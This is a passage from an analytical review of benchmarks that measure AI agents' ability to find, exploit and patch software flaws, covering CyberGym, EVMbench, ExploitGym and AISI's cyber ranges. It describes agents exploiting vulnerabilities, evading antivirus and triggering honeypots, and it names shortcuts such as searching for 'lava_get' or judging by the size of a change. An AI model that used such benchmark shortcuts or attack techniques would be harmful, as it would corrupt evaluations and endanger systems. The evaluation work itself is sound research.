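Planted flaws are a fair substitute only if agents that find them also find natural ones. Planted flaws may sit in code that is easy to reach, look out of place, or repeat the planter's habits. Researchers studied these problems when testing fuzzers, years before anyone tested agents.

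### Automatic planting before language models

LAVA runs a program on an ordinary input and tracks where each byte goes. It looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses, so changing them doesn't alter what the program does next. It then picks a later instruction that reads or writes memory, and adds code that compares those bytes with a fixed four-byte number. If they match, the instruction uses the wrong address and corrupts memory. LAVA also produces an input containing the number, which proves the flaw works. *EvilCoder* (2020) describes a method that instead makes existing safe code vulnerable.

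A fuzzer that guesses four bytes at random has one chance in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, of hitting the right number, so early results were poor. NYU Tandon's *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder* reports that many popular tools found only 2% of the planted flaws. But the number is also stored in the compiled program, where a tool can read it.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, with and without a list of the constants in each program. AFL found 15 of 861 planted flaws without the list and 655 with it. The list helped mostly because the planted flaws were all built the same way. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) had already noted that fairly simple techniques could find every flaw in LAVA-M, the best-known LAVA collection.

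A later version of LAVA tried to make the trigger harder by combining three values from the input, for example in the condition

xy − z = C

where C is a fixed number. Several fuzzers got around this by setting x and y to zero, which leaves −z = C and is no harder than the original comparison.

Bundt and colleagues also tested whether fuzzers that find planted flaws find natural ones. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted flaws, using more than 83 years of processor time. The fuzzers triggered 3,421 planted flaws. The programs also contained at least 50 publicly reported natural flaws, and the fuzzers found none of them.

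The test setup makes that contrast less damning. Most of the natural flaws cause a visible crash only with a sanitizer, and the team had left sanitizers off because LAVA's flaws crash without one. Another 17 flaws, in the network tool tcpdump, could be reached only with command-line options that the tests didn't use.

The location of the flaws is better evidence. Bundt and colleagues mapped the code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour, and measured how far outside it each flaw lay. In three programs, 172 of 204 planted flaws were at most one step away. This is expected, because LAVA plants flaws along a path that a known input already takes. The team also examined two natural flaws that should have been detectable in a program called file, and both lay behind at least two functions outside the easily reached code.

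Two flaws are too few to represent natural flaws. They also came from a program that OSS-Fuzz had tested for years, so the easy flaws were probably gone. Natural flaws in new, untested code may be as shallow as LAVA's. The study therefore shows that planted flaws were easier than those that survive long testing, which matter most for popular software.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities*, compared what an input has to do to trigger 2,669 planted flaws and 80 natural memory errors from 40 software products. The fixed values that programs checked for on the way to the natural flaws were single characters in 51% of cases and 32-bit whole numbers in 17%. For the planted flaws in LAVA-M, 92% were 32-bit whole numbers. Programs had also converted or recalculated the input in 61.8% of the natural cases, while LAVA's flaws mostly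 use a direct copy of it.

Flaws security experts wrote by hand were closer to the natural ones on both measures, with 40% single characters and conversions in 40% of cases. How a flaw is planted therefore matters at least as much as whether it was planted at all.

The differences between planted and natural flaws can change which tool looks best. Geng and colleagues cite a comparison in which the fuzzer Angora found almost all of LAVA's planted flaws and outperformed another fuzzer, AFL, but AFL did better on some natural flaws. LAVA's tests would be even easier for an agent with the source code than for a fuzzer, because the inserted code calls functions with names like "lava_get" and the agent could find the flaws with one text search.

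### Synthetic and realistic datasets for language models

In 2024, PrimeVul, a dataset of realistic flaws from real projects, raised the same question for language models. According to Korda and Evron, models did substantially worse on such flaws than on synthetic tests, and accuracy was on average 10.5% higher on synthetic datasets such as Juliet than on real-world ones.

Part of that gap may come from wrong labels in the datasets. Korda and Evron also cite a study of commonly used vulnerability datasets in which 20–71% of the labels were inaccurate and 17–99% of the samples were duplicates. A model that judges a program correctly loses a point if the label is wrong. This is less of a problem with planted vulnerabilities, because the people who plant them know what they changed. Later tests such as CyberGym rely less on labels and more on running the program, which confirms that a flaw exists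 whether it is planted or natural.

### DARPA's two competitions

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, has run two large competitions for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. For the first, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016, experts wrote programs with flaws in them to run on DECREE, an operating system made for the contest. The organisers controlled nearly everything, which made the results easy to check. But the programs were small and simplified, so success on them was weak evidence of how a system would perform on large projects.

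The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, used real open-source projects instead. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final together with its organisers. Seven teams' systems ran autonomously for about 143 hours, and most combined fuzzers with language models. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws, most of them inspired by past ones, and the systems could also earn points for natural flaws.

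DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these results:

| | Planted flaws | Natural flaws |
|---|---|---|
| In the code | 63 | unknown |
| Found | 54 | 18 |
| Patched | 43 | 11 |
| Detection rate | 86% | cannot be calculated |

The detection rate is the number of flaws found divided by the total number of flaws, so it depends heavily on an accurate total. The *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gave a total of 70 planted flaws, which made the detection rate 77%. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raised the rate to 86% even though the number found was still 54. The announcement also describes the 68% patched as a share of the flaws identified, but the 43 patched flaws are 68% of all 63 planted and 80% of the 54 found.

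Nobody knows how many natural flaws a project contains. In a later count, Zhang and colleagues report 25 flaws found and 12 patched. Those 25 would be half of the natural flaws if the projects contained 50, but 1% if they contained 2,500. The same problem applies to the 22 zero-days that GPT-5 found in the CyberGym search. Such finds prove that a system can discover new flaws, but they don't measure how many it missed.

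DARPA's figure of 54 million lines of code doesn't solve this, because the number of flaws found per line would be low whether the systems were bad at finding flaws or the code had few. The figure probably also counts the same code several times. The 24 projects in the scored challenges have about 9.6 million lines in total, and Wireshark, a network analysis program with 4.9 million lines, appeared in seven challenges.

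The overlap between teams could give a rough estimate of the total number of flaws. If two teams search independently and find *a* and *b* flaws, with *m* in common, the total is about *ab/m*. For example, if each team finds ten flaws and five are the same, the estimate is 20. But the teams used similar fuzzers and models, so they would tend to find the same easy flaws. That increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, and flaws that no team's method could find would not be counted at all.

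The 86% counts a flaw as found if any of seven systems found it, so each system's own rate was no higher and usually lower. It is also hard to compare with the semifinal rate, which DARPA puts at 37%. DARPA (2024) reported 22 planted flaws found there and 15 patched, plus one natural flaw in the database SQLite. The systems had improved a year later, but the organisers had also changed the projects, the flaws and the rules.

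### How natural were the competition's planted flaws?

Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the planted flaws were to find by running an ordinary fuzzer on the affected programs, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours per entry point. Over three runs, it found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. OSS-Fuzz had already fuzzed many of these projects, so a natural flaw that a fuzzer can reach in six hours would usually have been fixed long ago. This result fits what Bundt and colleagues found with LAVA, although here people wrote the flaws by hand. The organisers made some of the flaws easy on purpose. According to their notes, most of those in Wireshark and two other projects were there to test patching and the recognition of duplicates.

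The planted flaws also reflected their planters' habits. Some were backdoors in the style of CTF challenges, marked with the word "flag", and a system could fix them by deleting the code. In a network tool called shadowsocks, the organisers repeated one mistake five times in the same function. Three teams recognised the pattern and so patched some copies they had not triggered. Counting all five as separate successes overstates the sample size.

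The size of a code change could also reveal a planted flaw. In 32 of the 48 scored challenges, the systems had to check whether a change to a project introduced a flaw. The changes with a planted flaw had 163 to 1,407 lines, while those without one had 3,200 to over a million. A system with this information could have told the two groups apart without reading any code.

Planted flaws can also be unusually hard to trigger. Two flaws planted in the download tool curl required an input that would still be correct after several scrambling or encryption steps, and no team triggered either. They seem more like CTF puzzles than typical programming mistakes.

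Still, the competition tested much more than ordinary fuzzing. The teams' systems found 22 planted flaws that Zhang and colleagues' fuzzer missed, and the researchers credit this mostly to language models. In 15 of those cases, the systems were given the change that contained the flaw, which narrowed the search considerably.

### CWE-bench and other ways to plant a flaw

CWE-bench is named after the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software flaw. Its 250 tasks cover 185 of these types in eight programming languages. For each task, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues took a real project that already had a known vulnerability and planted new flaws in it. They then wrote attacks that exploit the new flaws and tests that check whether the software still works.

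The agent gets the project and a description of what an attacker might do, but it isn't told what kind of flaw to look for, where it is or how many places need fixing. It has one hour and no internet access, and it passes only if its repairs stop the attacks and the software still works. The grader rejects the published fix for the older vulnerability, so remembering that fix isn't enough.

The top score of 67% on an average attempt doesn't estimate the share of real flaws that the agent would repair. The 250 tasks cover 185 types of flaw, so most types have only one or two tasks, whereas in real software some mistakes are far more common than others. The agent also gets no credit for repairing a natural flaw that the testers didn't know about.

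The team published 100 tasks and held back 150. At release, the eleven agents' scores on the two sets differed by an average of 2.7 percentage points, regardless of which was higher. This gap does not measure leakage, since the public tasks had only just appeared. Taking direction into account, the agents scored an average of only 0.7 points higher on the public tasks.

The gap is a useful baseline for later models, which may have trained on the public tasks. At release, individual agents ranged from 6.3 points lower on the public tasks to 7.8 points higher. A later model would therefore need to score at least 8 points higher on the public tasks for its gap to stand out from this variation, and smaller leaks would probably go unnoticed.

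Other benchmarks plant flaws in different ways. The table uses figures that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compiled. The last column shows how many categories each benchmark covers from the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of security risks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Code | Flaws | OWASP categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-bench | 250 | Real projects | Newly planted | 10 |
| ZeroDayBench | 22 | Real projects | Transplanted from other projects | 4 |
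| PatchBench | 213 | Real projects | Planted | 1 |
| SecProbe | 353 | Written by a language model | Planted | at least 5 |
| CyberGym-E2E | 920 | Real projects | Natural, from OSS-Fuzz | 1 |

A transplanted flaw, like those in ZeroDayBench, began as a developer's real mistake, so it is less likely to reflect the habits of the person who planted it. But it may not fit the surrounding code, and a model trained on text about the original may recognise it. ZeroDayBench also has only 22 tasks, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of 21 percentage points.

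In SecProbe, a language model wrote the whole codebase. This avoids the problem of models having seen the code in training, and costs far less than SRE-Bench's handwritten programs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues object that such code differs from real software. The agents under test may also find the code unusually easy to follow if a similar model wrote it. But language models write a growing share of real software, so this kind of test may become more realistic.

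### The bias in natural collections

Collections of natural flaws are also biased, because they contain only flaws that somebody found, and the method of finding them determines what kinds they include. CyberGym, for example, contains mostly memory errors in C and C++ that a fuzzer could reach. CyberGym-E2E has almost four times as many tasks as CWE-bench but covers only one of the ten OWASP categories. A high score on CyberGym-E2E is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent handles missing permission checks or faulty logins.

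If the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge had used only flaws that an ordinary fuzzer can find, they would have kept three-quarters of the C flaws and about a sixth of the Java flaws. They would also have lost all 22 flaws that the teams' systems found and the fuzzer didn't, and with them most of the evidence that language models improve on fuzzing. Bundt and colleagues warn that tests built from known flaws may also favour small improvements to the methods that found them.

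Collections of natural vulnerabilities can also be too easy a test, because they contain only flaws that somebody has managed to find, and attackers would most like to discover the ones everyone has missed. Planted flaws don't fully fix this, because people can only plant mistakes they have thought of and can demonstrate with an attack.

A fairer comparison would put both kinds of flaw in the same code and give agents the same instructions. CWE-bench's projects would suit this because each had a natural flaw before the testers added theirs. If agents repaired the planted flaws much more often than the natural ones, the planted flaws would probably be too easy. Equal scores would be harder to interpret, because an agent might have seen the natural flaw and its fix in training.

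## How much of the work does the task description do for the agent?

A real codebase makes a security test more realistic only if the agent has to search it. Even when the project is large and the flaw is naturally occurring, the task description may spare the agent most of that search by revealing the flaw's location. The typical description in CyberGym has only 24 words, but they may include the name of the faulty function.

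People who attack or defend software also start with different amounts of information, so no single amount is right for every test. Some benchmarks therefore test agents on the same flaws with different amounts of information. The table lists the levels that CyberGym and BountyBench use, with an example of who might have that information in practice.

| What the agent gets | CyberGym | BountyBench | Who might have it |
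|---|---|---|---|
| Only the code | Level 0 | No information | Someone looking for a zero-day |
| The type of weakness | – | Weakness type | Someone checking for one kind of mistake at a time |
| A short description | Level 1 | Weakness type and report title | Someone who has read a public notice |
| The location | Level 2 | Full report | A developer who has received a detailed report |
| The fix | Level 3 | – | An attacker whose targets haven't installed the update |

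### CyberGym's four levels

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 at all four levels. It reproduced 3.5% of the flaws with the code alone and 9.4% when it also received a description of a couple of dozen words. Level 2 added a crash trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program crashed, with file names and line numbers. Level 3 added the patch and the corrected code. GPT-4.1 scored well above 9.4% at both of these levels.

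The description is a strong hint because it comes from the developers' note on the fix. Whoever wrote that note had already diagnosed the flaw, while a user who reports a crash usually knows much less. Wang and colleagues also instructed GPT-4.1 to keep any function and file names when it rewrote the notes.

The agents' commands give some idea of how the hints helped. With the code alone, GPT-4.1 used simple search commands an average of 31.7 times per task. The description barely changed that (30.1), so it seems to have helped mainly by telling the agent what to look for. The crash trace cut the average to 22.1. With the patch, it rose again to 27.2, possibly because the agent had a second copy of the code to look through.

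Even when the task description gives a flaw's exact location, the agent still has to build an input that triggers it. In SWE-Test, Shi and colleagues told agents the exact line to reach, and the agents still failed in most attempts. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that even human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

CyberGym scores have risen sharply since the GPT-4.1 runs. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies now claim more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst. The post adds that most published results still come from Level 1. These scores are good evidence that current agents can produce a crash when given a short diagnosis of the flaw. They don't show how often the agents would have found the flaw without the diagnosis. The threefold difference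 measured with GPT-4.1 is too old to correct for this.

### BountyBench's graded hints

BountyBench adds information in smaller steps. For the flaw in Lunary that let one user delete another's project, the agent first gets only the code, a running copy of the system and logins for two users. Next it gets the weakness type, "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key", and then the title of the original report, which reveals that a user can delete any organisation's project. The full report adds the file, the line numbers and the steps to reproduce the attack.

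Zhang and colleagues gave eight agents up to three attempts at each level. The agents found between 0% and 12.5% of the flaws without hints, and exploited between 32.5% and 67.5% when given the full report. A simple agent based on GPT-4.1 found none of the 40 flaws on its own but exploited 55% of them after reading the reports.

The report accounts for only part of the difference between those two scores. In the exploitation task, the agent also gets a checking program that defines what counts as success, and whatever else it needs for the attack, such as the ID of the project to delete in Lunary. In the detection task, the agent has to decide for itself what would count as harm.

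The smallest hint, the type of weakness, nearly doubled the eight agents' combined notional bounties, from $9,700 to $18,705. The number of flaws found may not have doubled, because a few flaws with large bounties can make up most of the total and a flaw found by three agents counts three times.

Zhang and colleagues point out that there are fewer than 1,000 weakness types, so an agent could in principle try them one by one instead of being told the right one. That makes this hint less artificial than it looks. However, trying them could take hundreds of runs per program, and in most runs the agent would be looking for a flaw that isn't there, so an agent prone to false alarms would raise many of them.

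The amount of information also affects how well a test can compare agents. When Zhang and colleagues gave little or no information, many agents had the same low score, while scores differed more with fuller reports. They expect the reverse once agents can solve nearly every task with a full report. Testers can then make the benchmark harder by removing hints, which takes much less work than building new tasks.

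### What agents find without a hint

CyberGym-E2E tests newer models without a description. In its patch-only setting, the agent gets a crashing input and the resulting error report, and only has to fix the flaw. In the end-to-end setting, it gets the code and the tools to build it, and has to find a flaw, trigger it and fix it. Shi and colleagues allowed 90 minutes and normally $10 per task. The table gives the results for all 920 tasks.

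| Model | Fixed the flaw, given a crashing input | Found and fixed any flaw | Found and fixed the disclosed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that discovery is the main bottleneck. Their results do show that the difficulty comes before the patch. GPT-5.4 produced a crash in 67.9% of tasks and went on to produce a working fix in 65.9%, so it repaired nearly every flaw it triggered. But to produce a crash, an agent must both find a flaw and build an input that triggers it, and the test doesn't measure these separately. The flaws that agents find themselves are also probably easier to fix than average.

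Removing the cost limit partly made up for the missing information. Claude Opus 4.6 gained nearly 25 percentage points in the end-to-end setting but less than 2 points when it already had a crashing input. With a large enough budget, an agent can sometimes do the searching that a hint would save it. Tests with a tight cost limit may therefore overstate how much a well-funded attacker needs the hint.

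Shi and colleagues write that successful agents in the end-to-end setting typically began by taking keywords from the vulnerability description, although agents in that setting are not supposed to see it. This may be an error in the write-up, but if some agents did receive a description, the end-to-end scores overstate what they can do without one.

The scores also depend heavily on which flaws count. GPT-5.4 found and fixed some flaw in 65.9% of tasks, but found and fixed the disclosed flaw in only 22.2%. In their paper on SWE-Test, Shi and colleagues object to tests that count only one disclosed flaw, because an agent that finds a different real flaw gets no credit. They add that the share of known flaws an agent finds is a biased measure of its ability, because the total number of flaws is unknown.

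Crediting only the disclosed flaw can hide almost all of the difference between two agents. In CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.4 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 22 points when any flaw counts, but by less than 2 when only the disclosed one does. The original CyberGym has the same problem at Level 0, where an agent gets no credit for an input that also crashes the patched version. Across all their experiments, Wang and colleagues collected 759 such inputs, which led them to nine zero-days. This is much less of a problem at Level 1, where the agent is told which flaw to reproduce.

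If every flaw counts, an agent can pass by finding the easiest one, because the programs in CyberGym-E2E are old versions that may contain several flaws developers have since fixed. A tester should count any serious flaw when the question is whether an agent could break into a program somehow, but needs the lower score to know whether the agent would catch a particular dangerous mistake.

SWE-Test includes a mode that doesn't use a list of known flaws. Five models each spent 12 hours on each of 11 programs, starting from inputs that a fuzzer had collected over 72 hours, and the score was how much additional code their inputs made the program run. The models also found 13 confirmed bugs in six of the programs. The model with the highest score found the most bugs and the one with the lowest found none, but five models are too few to establish a close link between score and bugs found. An input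 can also run faulty code without exposing the fault. Shi and colleagues mention a flaw in the video library FFmpeg on a line that fuzzers had run more than five million times without detecting it.

### Smart contracts and the role of hints

Researchers disagree about whether finding the flaw is the hardest part of attacking a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers funds. Anyone can send a transaction to a contract, so a mistake in its code may let an outsider take all its funds, and the transfer usually can't be reversed. Blockchains are convenient for testing because testers can make a private copy, or fork, of the whole chain as it stood at a particular moment and run an attack on it.

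In February 2026, OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMbench, a set of 120 flaws from 40 projects that had been through public auditing contests. Agents had to detect the flaws, fix them, or exploit them on a local blockchain. The best scores were 45.6% for detection and 72.2% for exploitation. They aren't directly comparable, because the exploitation tasks use only 24 selected flaws.

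Hints raised agents' success rate on EVMbench from 63% to 96% for exploiting vulnerabilities and from 39% to 94% for repairing them, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) gives the exploitation figures as 65.2% and 95.7% in one place and 62.5% and 95.8% in another. The first pair matches 15 and 22 successes out of 23, and the second matches 15 and 23 out of 24, so the two published versions of the EVMbench paper probably differ by one in the number of vulnerabilities tested. EVMbench's developers concluded that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck".

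The repair results support that conclusion fairly well, since GPT-5.2 fixed 90.2% of the flaws once it knew which mechanism was broken. The exploitation results support it less, since knowing the mechanism raised GPT-5.2's score from 62.5% to 76.4%, and it reached 95.8% only with additional hints about grading. If those hints covered what the grader checks, more than half of the improvement came from knowing the goal of the attack rather than from help finding the flaw.

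### 110 failed attempts on real incidents

Peng and colleagues doubted that EVMbench's scores would hold for contracts in use. About 36 of its 40 projects came from contests that ended before August 2025, so models may have seen the flaws in training. The researchers collected 22 real attacks that took place after mid-February 2026, later than the release of every model they tested. To test exploitation, they forked the blockchain one block before each attack and gave each agent six hours. An attempt succeeded only if the agent's transactions made a net profit.

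Claude Opus 4.6 detected the most incidents, 13 of the 20 that the team could grade (65%). In separate runs, five agents each tried to exploit all 22 incidents, and all 110 attempts failed. Peng and colleagues say this directly contradicts EVMbench's conclusion about discovery.

Even 22 failures don't prove that an agent can never succeed. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 22 failures in a row is (1 − p)²². Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

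p = 1 − 0.05^(1/22) ≈ 0.13

A single agent's true success rate on incidents like these could therefore be as high as about 13%. Treating all 110 attempts as independent would lower that limit to 2.7%, but the five agents faced the same 22 incidents, and when one agent fails on an incident, the others often will too. Even a 5% success rate could be worthwhile for a criminal who can try many contracts.

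Chance can't explain the whole fall, though. On EVMbench's original tasks, Peng and colleagues' best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 9 of 16 (56%). An agent with a similar success rate on the incidents would almost certainly have exploited at least one.

The cause of the fall is much harder to identify, because several conditions changed at once. The code was new to the models, but this is unlikely to be the main reason, since seven of the eight agents tested for detection scored higher on the incidents than on the original tasks. That comparison is imperfect because each incident has a single flaw that an attacker had already found worth exploiting, which may make it easier to spot. Training on descriptions of an attack might also help a model more with carrying it out than with detecting the flaw.

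The incidents also had a more complicated environment. EVMbench puts the contracts on a fresh local chain, while the incidents ran on a copy of a real chain, with real balances and many other contracts that could affect the attack. Agents had to obtain the tokens they needed, too. Real attackers often do this with a flash loan, which they take out and repay within the same transaction. Peng and colleagues observed that agents often failed to combine the loan, the necessary approvals and the attack into one working sequence.

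Peng and colleagues also graded more strictly than EVMbench, which gives partial credit for draining some of the funds. They list the lack of hints as another reason their test was harder. The missing hints may explain the difference from EVMbench's 96%, but GPT-5.2 had already exploited about 63% of the flaws before it was given any. They acknowledge that the stricter setting accounts for part of the fall, but they can't tell from their experiment how much.

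The incidents show that discovery isn't always the main obstacle, but the claim may still hold for EVMbench's own tasks, where agents had less to do after finding a flaw. The 65% detection score may overstate how well the agents understood the incidents, because the language model that graded their reports gave credit if the right flaw was among the findings and didn't penalize false alarms. In the exploitation runs, the agents had to find the flaw again. A direct test would give them a correct diagnosis of each incident and measure how many they could then exploit.

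Nobody appears to have published such a test, or a rerun of the 22 incidents with newer models. The closest substitute is *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark that uses 541 attacks from 2020 to 2026. Its exploitation task also runs on forks of real blockchains, but the agent is told which function is faulty and which of five types of flaw it has. In one case, the function is "burn", which destroys tokens, and the type is "input validation". The contract didn't check who was calling, so anyone could destroy another holder's tokens, and the attacker made $8.6 million. An agent given those two hints has very little left to discover.

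On 200 of these attacks, GPT-5.5 captured an average of 43.7% of the original attacker's profit and Claude Opus 4.7 captured 42.3%, with each case capped at 100%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had failed on all 22 of Peng and colleagues' incidents, captured 37.4%. A realistic copy of the blockchain therefore doesn't by itself prevent agents from exploiting contracts. The hints may explain Opus 4.6's higher score, but the attacks also came from a public collection that includes working code for each one, which the models may have seen.

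Huang and colleagues' repair results also suggest that a diagnosis can help agents less than EVMbench's 94% implies. The agents knew the faulty function, the type of flaw and the original attack transaction. GPT-5.5's patches blocked the attack in 47.9% of cases, but blocked it while still allowing past legitimate transactions in only 23.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but all except 1.1% of them failed because they also stopped legitimate use.

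## What do live systems and defenders add, and do benchmark scores predict results there?

The agents that failed on all 22 smart-contract incidents had to deal with a whole blockchain as well as a faulty contract. Attacks on other software also depend on more than the flaw itself. The operating system has protections that can stop an attack even after a program has crashed, a company's network has many machines besides the vulnerable one, and someone may be watching the logs. Most benchmarks leave these things out, but testers have begun to add them, and a few now run agents on real devices and services.

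### From a crash to a working exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests how often agents can turn a crash into a working exploit. Its 898 tasks use flaws from real software: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to make the target run unauthorized code, and it proves success by reading a secret string that only such code can reach.

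The team switched the standard protections off in the main runs, then reran the solved tasks with them on. Some of these protections put a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses, while others detect overwritten memory or confine the damage to a sandbox.

| Model | Solved without protections | Solved again with protections | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
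| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

With protections on, even Mythos Preview exploited only about 5% of the 898 flaws. The protections clearly work against most of these agents, but the table probably overstates their effect. An agent that solves a hard task once will often fail on a second attempt, and the team doesn't report a second attempt without protections for comparison. If Mythos Preview could repeat only 70% of its 157 successes without protections, its total would drop to about 110 even with protections still off.

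The scores may also look low because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. The team does not have a working exploit for every task. The agents in all its experiments together solved 239 tasks, so the highest possible score is between 239 and 898.

Mythos Preview read the secret string in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it used a different flaw from the one it was supposed to exploit. GPT-5.5 read the string in 210 tasks and used a different flaw in 90 of them. Wang and colleagues leave these cases out of the main score, so it understates the threat from an attacker who can use any flaw.

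These results date from May 2026 and are already out of date for the strongest models. The security company NeuralTrust reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 17.5% for Mythos Preview in the table. The two scores may come from different settings, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

### Attacks across several machines

*Shell or Nothing* (2025) objects that benchmarks typically have only one vulnerable service per target, and that some agents need a hint about where to start. A professional hired to test a company's defences may get only a range of network addresses. A cyber range is closer to that situation because it simulates a network of several machines, and the agent has to carry an attack through many steps.

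AISI built The Last Ones, a range that imitates a company's network. It has about 20 machines in four separate parts, and the full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

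GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 in the same round. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before.

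Ten attempts are too few to measure these differences well. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as large as 3 versus 6 successes would appear about 37% of the time. The completions of Cooling Tower are stronger evidence of progress.

A long attack also magnifies small differences in reliability. If an agent completes each step with probability q, and the steps are independent, it completes all 32 with probability

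P = q^32

This gives 3% for q = 0.90, 30% for q = 0.963 and 60% for q = 0.984. Raising the success rate on single steps by two percentage points can therefore double the number of completed attacks. The formula is a rough model, because some steps are much harder than others and an agent can retry a failed step. But it helps explain why two agents with similar scores on short tasks can differ a lot on a range.

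AISI says its ranges are easier than real networks in several ways. They have no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The attack also starts from inside the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It plans to build ranges with monitoring and real-time response.

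### Harmless machines and a simulated defender

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight ranges that include some of these missing parts. Of their 156 machines, 113 play no part in the attack and only distract the agent. Some ranges have antivirus software, and some machines restart periodically, so an agent that hasn't secured a way back in loses its access. In some ranges, a second AI agent acts as a defender and reacts to suspicious behaviour such as repeated failed logins.

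The benchmark also has a separate track with 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. Of these, 56 were already public, 18 were zero-days that the team reported to the developers, and 36 were planted behind ordinary application functions. The table shows the average results over three attempts for six agents that got only a starting address.

| Model | Web flaws exploited | Range targets compromised |
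|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% |

With detailed hints, the best scores rose to 33.0% on the web applications and 46.3% on the ranges. The range percentages are consistent with 41 scored targets. If that is the total, the margin of error on GPT-5.5's 31.7% is around 14 points. Its lead over the other five is large enough to be convincing, but the order of the next four could easily be due to chance.

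On the web applications, agents failed mostly because they never reached the faulty page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. A benchmark that gives the agent the address of the faulty page would not measure this problem.

On the ranges, agents spent many steps on machines that had no weakness. They also stopped looking too early after a success. In one range, several agents broke into a company wiki but didn't search it for the passwords that would have let them continue. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for this kind of work, failed on the same attack.

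The defences had mixed results. When antivirus software removed a file that an agent had placed on a machine, the agent could often change the file and regain access. But agents repeatedly triggered honeypots, which are decoy services that alert defenders when anyone interacts with them, and their actions generated warnings in the logs. On a closely monitored network, such mistakes could end an attack.

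Liu and colleagues don't report scores for the same range with the simulated defender both on and off, so their results show that agents behave noisily but not how many attacks a defender would have stopped. Comparing scores with and without the defender would be fairly easy and more informative than another set of average scores.

### RAND's case for active defenders

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, compared AI agents with people who had attempted the same CTF challenges in an earlier study. The participants included novices and technical users, some with a background in security. They had eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025, but they almost never solved the harder challenges. The agents, Claude Code with the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each challenge in under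 an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real security knowledge.

This is good evidence that people without training can now solve challenges that were out of their reach in 2025. It isn't a comparison with professional attackers. The agents had newer models and could also run commands themselves, and the result doesn't show which change mattered more.

One agent saved time by building on changes a different model had already made to the same target. A real attacker could do the same if a company doesn't clean up properly after a break-in. But in a test, failing to reset the target can raise the next agent's score.

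Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need active defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. Agents are close to solving every CTF challenge, and ranges without defenders may soon be too easy as well. AI may also make defenders more effective, which a test without defenders can't measure.

They acknowledge that such tests cost more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. This dependence makes agents hard to compare, because a low score could mean a weak agent or a strong defender. An automated defender makes the test easier to repeat but may be much easier to fool than a person who knows the network. Testing agents against both would at least show how much the results differ.

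### An exercise in a defended cloud

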